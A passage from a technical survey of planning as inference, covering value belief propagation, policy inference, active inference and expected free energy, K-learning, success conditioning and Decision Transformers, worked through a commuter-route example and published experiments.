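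The same framework covers determinization in hindsight, an older shortcut that plans as if the agent knew all random events in advance. With that knowledge, the commuter would take the crossing only when the barrier was up and would average 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 minutes, compared with 1 for the best real policy. The shortcut is too optimistic because it assumes the commuter knows the barrier's position in advance, not because it assumes the commuter can control it. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compute an upper bound on the determinized value without sampling, and prove that their bound on planning is at least as tight.

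### Plans that cannot react

Suppose roadworks close one of two lanes each morning, with equal probability, and the commuter sees which one only when she gets there. The open lane leaves her three minutes to spare and the closed one none, while the main road always leaves her two. Choosing a lane at breakfast would leave her 1.5 minutes on average, so a planner that compares fixed lists of turns sends her down the main road. It misses the better policy of taking whichever lane is open, which always leaves her three minutes. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that score whole plans without modeling states and actions jointly.

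Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a task to measure this effect. An agent moves among six locations, one of which is the goal, and can adjust a dial with settings from 0 to 5. With the dial at 5, it can reach the goal from any other location in one move, but the right move depends on where it is. Staying at the goal or turning the dial moves it to a random other location. At lower settings, any move is more likely to lead to the goal. The agent receives a reward only at the seventh and last time step. The reward is 1 for being at the goal with the dial at 5, and 0.33 for being there with the dial lower.

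Value belief propagation left the dial at 5, waited, moved to the goal at the end and received a reward of 1. A planner based on marginal MAP spent its first five actions turning the dial down to 0 and received 0.33. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13. The marginal MAP planner replanned at every step, but this did not help because each time it valued its options as if the rest of its action sequence were already fixed. The size of the gap means little because the task's designers could make it as large as they wanted by adding states and time steps.

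### Results by level of randomness

A broader test used 5,000 small synthetic MDPs with two-valued variables, two actions and four time steps. Each had one reward, given if a particular variable ended in a particular state. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues varied the randomness of the dynamics from none to the maximum, and kept the problems small enough to compute the true values for comparison. In highly random problems, value belief propagation estimated the best achievable utility more accurately than any other type of inference and chose better first actions, even though it is approximate and some of the others were exact. With little randomness, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better, because their theoretical disadvantage almost disappears in such problems while the approximation error of value belief propagation remains.

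The third test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, including elevator control, traffic and computer network maintenance. Each domain had ten instances of increasing difficulty, and each instance ran for 40 steps. The strongest competing method was SOGBOFA-LC, a marginal-MAP planner from the family that came second in the 2018 competition. Value belief propagation clearly outperformed it in Game of Life and the computer network, the two domains with substantial randomness (18% and 23% of the maximum). In the other four domains, randomness was below 5%, and value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods but not generally better. None of the six domains was as random as the synthetic problems in which value belief propagation had dominated, so the competition results support the theory only over a limited range of randomness.

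### Inferring a policy instead of a trajectory

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids optimistic dynamics by changing what the inference is about. The unknown is a whole deterministic policy, which assigns one action to each state, and its weight is

weight(π) = exp(expected return of π).

The method uses no optimality variables. For each policy, it averages the return over chance outcomes and then exponentiates, whereas exact conditioning exponentiates the return of each trajectory and then averages. The commuter's two policies have weights of exp(1) and exp(0.6), so she takes the crossing with probability 0.40, as she does under Levine's correction.

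Policy inference and entropy-regularized control differ when an agent can return to a state. In Tolpin's example, the agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives no reward and, with equal probability, ends the episode or returns the agent to the same choice. Under policy inference, the agent takes the rewarded action with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. Under entropy-regularized control, the probability is 0.55, because returning gives the agent another entropy bonus. Returning adds nothing under policy inference, because a sampled policy makes the same choice on every visit.

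Keeping the expected return as the objective makes planning harder to compute. The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and the exponential of an expected return does not generally split into one factor per step, so the backward messages no longer apply. Tolpin uses variational sequential Monte Carlo, which simulates several candidate policies together, gives more weight to those with higher returns and trains a network to propose better ones. A single simulated episode gives only a noisy estimate of a policy's expected return, so the candidates have to share the same random events, or luck will influence their weights. When Tolpin removed the sharing in a small grid world, the agent often headed straight for the goal along a path from which it could slip into a swamp. The program must also store every action and random outcome that a candidate might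 meet again, which restricts the current version to discrete states.

As with optimality variables, the result depends on the scale of the rewards. In Triangle Tireworld, a driving task in which a flat tire can strand the agent, the method reached the goal in 47% of episodes on the easiest instance tested. When all rewards were divided by five, it reached the goal in 57%, about the same as soft actor-critic. An exact distribution over policies would favor the best policies more strongly as the rewards grew, so the lower success rate with larger rewards suggests that the approximation failed.

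Comparisons on other tasks were mixed. In blackjack at the default settings, policy inference lost 0.19 of a bet per hand and soft actor-critic lost 0.32, compared with 0.06 for optimal play. Soft actor-critic's loss fell to 0.08 when Tolpin reduced its entropy bonus to a hundredth. In a course-scheduling task, each method had the better average return on some instances, and neither reliably completed the harder ones. Tolpin presents the experiments as a comparison of two objectives and does not claim that policy inference earns more reward.

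## Active inference and the value of gathering information

Knowing whether the barrier is up would give the commuter an average of 1.4 minutes to spare instead of 1, so she should be willing to spend up to 0.4 minutes finding out. A planner can calculate this value only if it accounts for how its later choices will depend on what it learns. Active inference, a theory of brain and behavior associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, instead adds a term for information to the quantity that the agent optimizes.

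### Free energy in perception and action

An active inference agent has a generative model, which assigns a joint probability p(o,s) to observations o and the hidden states s behind them. The agent cannot see s, so it holds a belief q(s) about it. Variational free energy measures how poorly the belief and the model account for an observation:

F = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − ln p(o),

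where E averages over q. The divergence cannot be negative, so F is never less than −ln p(o), the surprisal of the observation.

Suppose the commuter thinks there is a 50% chance that it rained overnight. The pavement is wet after 90% of rainy nights and, because of street cleaning, after 10% of dry ones. She sees that the pavement is wet. If she keeps her 50% belief, F is 1.20. If she revises it to 90%, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to 0.69. This is the surprisal, which is the lowest value of F that any belief can give.

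According to *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020), an agent minimizes free energy by changing its beliefs or by sampling parts of the world that conform to them. Active inference turns this into a theory of purposeful action by biasing the agent's model to assign high probability to the observations the agent prefers. If a commuter's model gives a 95% chance to standing on the platform before nine, being late has a surprisal of 3.0 nats and being on time 0.05. She can bring about the less surprising observation by leaving earlier.

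### Expected free energy in a T-maze

Planning concerns observations that have not arrived yet, so active inference scores each plan π by its expected free energy. (The literature calls a fixed sequence of actions a "policy", but "plan" avoids confusion with a rule that responds to states.) *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes the score as

G(π) = −E[KL(q(s|o,π)‖q(s|π))] − E[ln p_C(o)],

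where p_C is the distribution of preferred observations. The first term is the information gain, the average change in belief that the observations will cause. The second is the goal-seeking part. Lower scores are better, and the agent chooses plans with probabilities proportional to exp(−G).

The same score equals risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent expects and those it prefers, and ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden states.

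The standard test is a T-maze. One of two equally likely arms holds a reward, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which. In the version used in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, only the cue is informative. The agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.65 to ending in the rewarded arm and 0.09 to each of the other four locations. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.43 and −2.43, so an agent that picks an arm blindly averages −1.43.

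| Plan | Average log preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm | −1.43 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Right arm | −1.43 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Cue, then left arm | −1.43 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Cue, then right arm | −1.43 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

All four plans score equally on preferences alone, and on that basis any penalty for time or effort would make the cue plans worse than the direct ones. Adding the information gain of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 makes each cue plan twice as probable as a direct one. After reading the cue, the agent plans again and goes to the correct arm.

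The tie arises because each row fixes the arm in advance. A planner that could represent "go where the cue points" would expect −0.43 instead of −1.43 and would visit the cue for the reward alone. Information gain is therefore a substitute for working out how to use the information, and it can be a poor one. A billboard that settled two yes-or-no questions about irrelevant parts of the agent's model would provide 1.39 nats of information gain, so the table's method would rank it above the cue.

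### Where the preferences go

Control as inference and active inference both treat action as variational inference. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) examines three differences between them and finds that two can be removed. The first is that active inference usually infers fixed plans and control as inference usually infers policies, but each can infer both. The second is that active inference starts from partially observable problems, in which the agent gets observations instead of states, but control as inference can be extended to those too.

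Active inference and control as inference still differ in where they put the preferences. Control as inference keeps the model of the world accurate and adds optimality variables to it, while active inference builds the preferences into the model as a biased prior over observations. As a result, both objectives contain a divergence between beliefs about states, but active inference maximizes it, as information gain, and control as inference minimizes it. Control as inference therefore explores only through its entropy bonus, which makes the agent try actions at random instead of seeking out what it doesn't know. When Millidge and colleagues moved the bias from the prior over observations to the likelihood (the probability of an observation given a state), active inference became control as inference for ordinary MDPs.

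The choice also affects how easily the model can be used for forecasting. An accurate model with separate optimality variables still gives a usable forecast to someone who ignores those variables. An active inference agent combines predictions and preferences in one distribution, so predicting when the commuter will arrive would first require removing her preferences.

### Whether expected free energy follows from free energy

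The information-seeking term would be better motivated if it followed from minimizing free energy over future observations. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), by Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, argues that it does not. The paper sets two conditions for a free energy of the future: it must be a divergence between a posterior and a generative model, and it must bound the log probability of future observations. The quantity that meets them differs from expected free energy in one place:

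free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p(o,s)]

expected free energy = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p(o,s)]

The natural extension uses the belief after the observation, while expected free energy uses the belief before it. Expected free energy therefore equals the natural extension minus the information gain, and subtracting that term needs a separate justification.

Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) claims a different derivation, in which results about systems in a nonequilibrium steady state imply that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of a future state. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) considers two settings and finds the foundations less settled. The first setting recovers every formulation of expected free energy in use, but nobody has justified its starting definition. It also allows only preferences that are compatible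 with the agent's sensors. (If a thermometer reads "warm" in 90% of warm rooms and 10% of cold ones, no belief about rooms makes a "warm" reading 99% probable, so the agent can't have that as its preference.) The second setting has a justification but yields only two of the formulations.

*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) starts from a different objective, which is to minimize the divergence between the agent's beliefs about the future, including observations, and its biased model. If both distributions agree on what observations imply about states, this divergence reduces to the risk term. Minimizing risk favors varied observations, whether they are informative or just noise. The ambiguity term in expected free energy cancels the preference for noise.

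### Information gain as a prior or an entropy correction

Since 2025, a group in Eindhoven has tried to recover expected-free-energy planning from ordinary variational inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* does this by multiplying the generative model by three "epistemic priors". The first favors plans that keep many states reachable, the second favors states with predictable observations, and the third favors observations that change beliefs about unknown parameters, such as which arm holds the reward. With these priors, the variational free energy splits into

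F = average G of the plans + complexity + constant,

where complexity is the cost of moving beliefs away from the predictive model.

The priors are unusual because they depend on q, the distribution that the optimization is supposed to find. An ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins, but here the optimization has to find a q consistent with the priors that q generates. The paper states that it constructed the priors to produce this decomposition. The result therefore shows that expected-free-energy planning can take the form of free energy minimization, but not that free energy minimization requires it.

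Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, rewrote the priors as entropy terms, which places active inference alongside the types of inference that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, then showed that planning needs both the epistemic terms and the correction that turns marginal inference into a search over policies. Without the correction, the epistemic terms put expected free energy inside marginal inference, which can still produce plans that depend on lucky outcomes.

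### What the experiments found

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* compared the objectives in three environments, using 200 episodes in each of the first two and 100 in the third.

| Method | T-maze: success | T-maze: visits to cue | Reactivity Maze: success | DoorKey: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 48% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Planning inference | 52% | 0% | 17% | 89% |
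| Inference with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Standard expected-free-energy planning | 100% | 100% | 61% | not run |
| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 100% | 94% | not run |

In the T-maze, the 48% and 52% are what guessing would give. The Reactivity Maze adds a hidden goal, a cue and a safe exit worth 0.33 to the dial task described earlier. Standard expected-free-energy planning visited the cue in only 66% of episodes in this maze, because it scores fixed plans, which don't account for how the agent could react to what it sees. Sophisticated Inference, an active inference method that searches a tree of possible observations and beliefs, accounts for these reactions. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door while seeing only the nine squares around it. The epistemic priors made no difference to its success rate, since the agent discovers the key and door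 by moving around. Planning inference needed fewer steps on average (27 against 31).

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) used the Reactivity Maze to separate having a reason to seek information from letting later actions depend on later states, and found that neither was sufficient alone. Without epistemic terms in its objective, the planner could let future actions depend on the hidden goal but still did not seek information. This is probably because such a planner can act as if it will know the goal whether or not it visits the cue, much like determinization in hindsight.

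Nuijten and colleagues tested their combined objective over 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, where a scan permanently sharpens the agent's sensors, the combined objective succeeded 96% of the time, as did an earlier method that rewards clear observations but not what they reveal about unknown parameters. The other methods succeeded 50–55% of the time. In RockSample, the agent can check whether a rock is good before collecting it, and each check gives a single noisy reading. Only the agent using the combined objective checked any rocks. It earned 4.01 on average, while the agents using other methods walked to the exit for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, where the agent must infer the positions of hazards from local signals, the combined objective succeeded 41% of the time and the next best method 24%.

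These gaps show what the information term adds to planners that otherwise lack one. They don't show that the term beats full planning over beliefs, because the comparison didn't include a solver that plans this way. RockSample itself comes from a 2004 paper by Smith and Simmons on such a solver.

Scale is also a problem. The full table of probabilities for the five-location T-maze has 180,256 entries at a horizon of four steps, and by the same formula a fifth step would raise that to 3.4 million. If the distribution is split into one factor per time step, the number of entries grows only linearly with the horizon, which let the program handle DoorKey. The computation required by the 2025 message-passing scheme still grows with the square of the number of states, and Nuijten and Lukashchuk acknowledge that they could not say what some of its components compute. The 2026 version works only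 with discrete states, is not guaranteed to converge, and needs a damping parameter that the researchers set by hand for each environment.

### Exploring an unknown environment

O'Donoghue and colleagues raised a parallel objection from within reinforcement learning, arguing that the usual algorithms for control as inference ignore how uncertain the agent is about its environment. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1.

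Over many rounds, the agent should try the second action immediately. If the reward is 2, the agent has found the best action, and if it is −2, the agent gets 3 less than the first action would have given and never tries the second again. The average regret, the shortfall against someone who knew the rewards from the start, is 1.5. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best, has an average regret of 2.

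Soft Q-learning, a typical "RL as inference" algorithm, uses the second action's expected payoff, which is 0. With 100 actions and a temperature of α = 1, it tries that action about once in 270 rounds, and at α = 0.2 about once in 14,600. Even at the best temperature, its regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

Their remedy is K-learning, which replaces the expected payoff with

α ln E[exp(payoff/α)],

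averaged over what the agent believes the payoff might be. At α = 0.2, this values the second action at 1.86, and the agent chooses it 43% of the time. Regret stays at or below 2.2. The formula is the same one that made the commuter too fond of the level crossing, but there it averaged over chance and here it averages over ignorance. Optimism about the barrier never pays off, because its position varies from morning to morning whatever she does. Optimism about an untried action leads the agent to try it, and the result settles the question. In larger problems, K-learning approximates the formula with a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries an action.

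The second test, DeepSea, is a square grid in which the agent drops one row per step, takes a small penalty per move, and finds a reward only if it moves right every time. Random exploration would need about 2ᴺ episodes on a grid of width N, or about a million for a width of 20. K-learning and Thompson sampling handled large grids, both in tabular form and with small neural networks, but soft Q-learning did not. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that "RL as inference" algorithms perform very well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and leave open how well K-learning scales to large problems.

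Active inference gives information value of its own. In the Bayes-optimal solution used as the standard, an observation is worth only the extra reward it makes possible, so the billboard in the maze would be worth nothing.

### Explanation or redescription

Active inference is part of a much broader claim, the free energy principle. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* describes how the principle grew from an account of message passing in the brain into a probabilistic interpretation of self-organization in general. On this view, a system persists by staying within a narrow range of states, and one can describe it as minimizing free energy.

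Because the principle is so broad, one can object that it redescribes behavior without explaining it. If we set the preferred distribution of the neighbor who logged his routes equal to the frequencies in his log, his risk is zero, and he appears to have minimized it perfectly. The same method works for someone who always rides over the hill. As long as preferences can be chosen to fit the behavior, no record of anyone's routes could be evidence against the principle.

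Its defenders can accept this. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy a "fairly universal objective function" and says that it produces fairly lifelike behavior "given a suitable generative model". The testable claims then come from the generative model. Similarly, physicists accept the principle of least action, although it yields no predictions until someone specifies the system. If the preferences are fixed in advance, an active inference model of an animal in a T-maze predicts that the animal will go to the cue first and will stop doing so once it knows where the food is. Millidge and colleagues also point to models that reproduce recorded neural effects, such as the brain's response to an unexpected stimulus in a series.

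Successes of this kind support the particular models more than the principle, and rival theories can often explain them too. A planner that maximizes only food would also visit the cue, provided it can anticipate how it will respond to what it learns there. The billboard is a better test because its information never helps the animal find food. If the information-seeking term is real, an animal should still give up some food to get that information, whereas a pure reward maximizer should not.

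## Why conditioning on success differs from maximizing expected return

A common way to improve a policy is to run it many times, keep the episodes that went well and train a model to imitate the actions in them. Language model developers do this when they sample many answers to a problem and fine-tune the model on the correct ones. The method doesn't explicitly estimate how good an action is or search over plans. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) identifies the optimization problem this method solves, which is more conservative than maximizing expected return.

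### One exact update

Suppose every episode ends in either success or failure, and let π₀ be the behavior policy. The success-conditioned policy π₊ chooses each action as often as π₀ chose it in the same state during episodes that later succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s).

Q(s,a) is now the probability of success after taking action a in state s and then following π₀, with no softening. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions π₀ takes, which is the overall probability of success from s. To get the new policy, we multiply each action's old probability by its probability of success and rescale so that the results add up to 1. This kind of update raised the commuter's probability of choosing the bicycle from 50% to 61.5%.

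Russo uses a choice between two slot machines to show how little one update can achieve. One machine pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and π₀ plays each half the time. The new policy plays the better machine with probability 0.5 × 0.505/0.5 = 0.505. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005, up from 0.5, whereas always playing the better machine would give 0.505. The update closes only 1% of the gap, and more data would not help, because the update is already exact. The gain is small because conditioning on success reproduces the mix of machines that winners played, and almost half of the winners played the worse one.

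### A trust region set by the data

A trust-region method looks for the best policy within a limited distance of the current one. It needs the limit because it judges actions by how well they work when the current policy makes all the other choices, and that judgment becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Russo proves that π₊ is the exact solution to a problem of this type. It maximizes the usual first-order estimate of improvement, subject to a limit on the chi-squared divergence

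χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ (π(a|s) − π₀(a|s))² / π₀(a|s),

where the sum runs over actions. The limit applies to a weighted total over states, and states count for more if successful episodes visit them more often.

In ordinary trust-region methods, the user chooses the limit. Here the data determine it through what Russo calls action-influence, the variance of Q(s,a) over the actions of π₀ divided by V(s)². Action-influence is large when the random choice of action strongly affects the chance of success, and zero when π₀ always takes the same action or all its actions work equally well.

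Russo's theorem also says that three quantities are equal at every state:

- the relative gain in success from choosing one action with π₊ and then going back to π₀;
- the chi-squared divergence between π₊ and π₀;
- the action-influence.

All three quantities equal 0.0001 for the slot machines. The success rate rises by 0.00005 from a base of 0.5, and the probability of each machine changes by 0.005, which gives 2 × 0.005²/0.5. The equality suggests a way to check a fine-tuned model. Developers can use the successful episodes they already have to measure how far the model has moved from the original, and a small change means little improvement. Russo leaves open how well this check works in large training runs, where the model only approximates π₊.

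The chi-squared limit restricts rare actions especially tightly. π₊ can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 1/V(s), so if π₀ succeeds half the time and takes an action that always succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, π₊ takes it only twice in 10,000. More generally, a fixed chi-squared limit lets the probability of an action rise from δ to the order of √δ, while a fixed limit on KL(π‖π₀) lets it rise to the order of 1/ln(1/δ). For a one-in-a-million action, √δ is 0.001 and 1/ln(1/δ) is about 0.07.

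This cautious update, if computed exactly, never lowers the success rate. If the agent uses π₊ for one action and π₀ afterward, its chance of success is the average of Q² under π₀, divided by V. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so this chance is at least V²/V = V. Because this holds in every state, using π₊ for the next action as well cannot lower the chance of success, and the same argument applies to each later action until the episode ends.

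The guarantee requires that π₀ chose its actions using only information in the recorded state. The commuter's log without the weather did not meet this condition. The guarantee also requires exact probabilities. For a trained network, Russo bounds the difference in success rate from π₊ by √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the network's excess prediction loss on successful episodes. The factor M reflects the mismatch between the states in those episodes and the states that π₊ visits. They can differ because some episodes succeeded through luck, which a policy cannot reproduce by copying their actions. In deterministic environments, M is 1. Text generation is deterministic in this sense because each new word fragment is added to the existing text. An excess loss of 0.02 nats therefore lowers the success rate by at most ten percentage points in text generation.

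REINFORCE, a classic policy gradient algorithm, is a special case of success conditioning. It collects episodes with the current policy, uses them to estimate which small change in the network's parameters would raise expected return fastest, makes that change and collects new episodes. Russo shows that when the model still equals π₀, the gradient of the imitation loss points in the same direction, scaled by one over the success rate. A program that takes a single imitation step before collecting new episodes is therefore running REINFORCE. If it takes many steps on the same successful episodes, it moves toward π₊ instead. This can be worthwhile because collecting new episodes often takes far more resources than extra training steps.

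### Return thresholds and luck

When rewards come in degrees, someone has to decide what counts as success. Russo describes a method that preserves the guarantee by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labeling each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. The average label then equals the average rescaled return. In practice, people more often set a threshold and count every episode above it as a success.

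The commuter's choice between the High Street and the level crossing shows how much the definition matters. The High Street always leaves her one minute to spare, while the level crossing leaves her three minutes on 20% of mornings and none on the rest. If she starts by taking each road half the time, she averages 0.8 minutes to spare.

| What counts as success | Success rate, High Street | Success rate, crossing | High Street after one update | Average minutes |
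|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label with probability return/3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.85 |
| At least one minute to spare | 1 | 0.20 | 83% | 0.93 |
| Three minutes to spare | 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 0.60 |

The one-minute threshold works better than the faithful labels because it separates the roads more sharply. The three-minute threshold separates them more sharply still, but in the wrong direction. Russo's formula captures both effects. The first-order gain from a substitute criterion, relative to the gain from faithful labels, is

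√(action-influence under the substitute / action-influence under faithful labels) × correlation,

where the correlation is between the advantages that the two criteria assign to the actions. In the commuter's case, the one-minute threshold gives 2.67 × 1 and the three-minute threshold gives 4 × (−1). The changes in the table match: +0.13 and −0.20 minutes, compared with +0.05 for faithful labels.

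Russo gives an example with 100 slot machines and a policy that plays them all equally often. One machine nearly always pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payouts cluster near 0 and 1, some more strongly than others. Moderately high thresholds improve the average payout much more than faithful labels do, but thresholds beyond a certain point make it lower than the original policy's.

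A simplified version of the example shows why. Suppose the 99 ordinary machines are identical, with a payout distribution from the middle of Russo's range. The special machine pays more than 0.8 on 92% of plays, compared with 30% for an ordinary machine. One update with a threshold of 0.8 raises the special machine's probability from 1% to 3.0%, while faithful labels raise it to 1.8%. But the special machine pays more than 0.99 on only 1.5% of plays, compared with 6.4% for an ordinary machine, so a threshold of 0.99 lowers its probability to 0.24%. In Russo's full version, a threshold this high also favors the most volatile of the ordinary machines.

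Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, had already described this problem for models that condition on an exact return, such as Decision Transformers. In their gambling example, one action always returns 1, a second returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and a third never returns exactly 1. If the training data contain each action equally often, a model conditioned on a return of 1 takes the first action two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time, for an average return of −0.17, even with infinite data. Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve the outcome it conditions on only if conditioning does not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. They therefore propose conditioning on the average return of a group of similar trajectories, with groups chosen so that membership is independent of luck.

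Optimality variables exponentiate the return and raise the same issue, which appears as the optimistic dynamics described earlier. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) show that nonlinear transformations of the reward can change which policy is optimal, and their proof allows only linear ones.

### Expecting one's later moves to be poor

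Conditioning on success can favor the wrong first move, even with a faithful definition of success. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem predictor-policy incoherence and illustrates it with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player puts down a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so the best strategy is to play them. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

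Now train a model on players who choose every card at random. After an opening heart, these players win half their games. After an opening diamond, they win only if the next two cards happen to be diamonds as well, which is a quarter of the time. Asked what a winner played first, the model gives the diamond a probability of

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

The model's answer matches its data, since two-thirds of the winners opened with a heart, but it is a poor guide to the model's own best move. It rates the opening by how random players would have continued. If the model opened with a diamond and kept conditioning on a win, it would play diamonds in both remaining rounds, because nothing else can win from there. A larger model or more games of the same kind would give the same answer. Douglas and colleagues compare the problem with auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model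 treats its own actions as evidence about something it never observed.

The example is consistent with Russo's guarantee. One update raises the success rate from 3/8 to 2/3, even though it makes the best opening less likely. The improvement comes from the later rounds. Updating only those and leaving the opening at 50% would have raised the success rate to 3/4.

The opening improves if we train a new model on games played by the updated policy and condition on winning again. The updated policy never wastes an opening diamond, so opening with the diamond now always wins, while opening with the heart still wins half the time. The second update therefore raises the probability of opening with the diamond from 1/3 to (1/3 × 1)/(1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

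| Updates | Probability of opening with a diamond | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

From the second update on, the odds of a diamond double each time.

Douglas and colleagues tested repeated conditioning in tic-tac-toe. They trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of its own games and repeated the process. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5, the conditioned model's average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round and 0.83 after two. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there, although the model moved first in every game in the fine-tuning data.

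The evidence that incoherence fell is weaker. Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by the KL divergence between the model's moves when conditioned on winning and its moves without that condition. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. For the second, it fell from 6.06 to 5.20 and then rose to 5.68. Their theory predicts that the measure approaches zero only after many rounds, so these figures do not contradict it. But the higher scores alone do not show that the model improved by becoming more coherent, since practice against this particular opponent could also have helped.

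Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could use incoherence as a safety measure by choosing training data that lead a model to underestimate its ability to carry out complex plans. Any such limit would be fragile, because developers often improve a model by fine-tuning it on its own successful outputs, which, according to Douglas and colleagues, removes the incoherence.

### Does repeated conditioning reach the best policy?

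Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy. Russo warns that progress could stall, because nothing in the method forces exploration and the policy could collapse onto a few actions too early. Whether the warning applies depends on the starting policy and on how accurately each update is calculated.

To prove convergence, Douglas and colleagues assume a fixed number of steps, finitely many states and actions, a yes-or-no reward at the end, exact conditioning, and a starting policy that gives every action nonzero probability in every state. With only one decision, an action's probability after k updates is proportional to its starting probability π₀(a) times its success rate to the power k, so probability eventually concentrates on the most successful actions. For longer episodes, the proof works backward from the last decision.

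They also claim in their proof that the process ends at the starting policy restricted to optimal actions, which is not true in general. Suppose one opening always wins, and another wins only if a second move, initially chosen at random, is right. Both openings are optimal with good play. If each starts at 50%, the first update changes them to 67% and 33%, and they stay there because both now win every time. The final policy is still optimal, so this error does not undermine the main conclusion.

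Štrupl and colleagues had proved convergence three years earlier for reward-weighted regression, an algorithm whose exact update has the same formula as success conditioning. They assume that rewards are strictly positive, that the starting policy gives every action some probability, and that the policy is represented exactly, by a table or function, rather than approximated by a neural network. They also note that the update leaves a deterministic policy unchanged, however bad it is.

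Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, take up Russo's question and drop the requirement that every action be possible at the start. They prove that exact repeated conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. Exact updates therefore cannot stall at a worse policy, but they also cannot introduce actions the starting policy never takes.

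Convergence can be slow. In Russo's example, each update multiplies the odds of choosing the better machine by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so reaching a probability of 99% takes 230 updates. Brun and Sun show that with a single decision, the number of updates needed to come within ε of the best value grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε). For longer problems with discounted rewards, their bound grows as (1/ε)^p, where p depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. Value iteration needs only on the order of log(1/ε) steps here. These are worst-case bounds, and typical problems may need far fewer updates.

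None of these theorems covers updates estimated from a limited number of episodes, where Russo's warning has most force. In a twelve-round version of the card game, suppose only twelve diamonds in a row win for certain. Among random players who win, one in 1,025 opened with a diamond. Exact conditioning would recover from this, because the odds of opening with a diamond double with each further update and become even after ten more. But a batch of 1,000 winning games has a 38% chance of containing no opening diamond. A policy fitted by counting the moves in such a batch would never open with a diamond again, however many more updates followed.

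## Sequence models that act by predicting a high return

A return-conditioned model trains on every episode, including the failed ones that success conditioning discards. It receives each episode's return as an extra input, so it learns how the behavior policy acted in low-return episodes as well as high-return ones. To get good behavior, a user enters a high return and carries out the action that the model predicts.

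Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this approach in 2019. He called it upside-down reinforcement learning because it predicts the action from the return, whereas ordinary methods predict the return from the action. Early versions alternated between training the model and collecting new episodes with it. Researchers then applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try anything out.

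### The Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known offline version. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which reads a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Each time step contributes three tokens: the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards still to come), the state and the action. The network is trained only to predict each logged action from the tokens before it. Chen and colleagues found no benefit in also training it to predict states or returns.

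At run time, the user enters a starting state and a desired return. The network predicts an action, the agent carries it out, and the program subtracts the resulting reward from the desired return before the next prediction.

In the commuter example without the level crossing, suppose each minute lost against the fastest option gives a reward of −1. The three routes then have returns of 0 for the towpath, −1 for the High Street and −2 for the hill. If the commuter requests −1, the network predicts a right turn at her door, because only the High Street mornings had that return. The turn loses her a minute, so the remaining request is 0, and at the fork the network predicts the High Street.

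With unlimited data, the learned policy for a requested return g is

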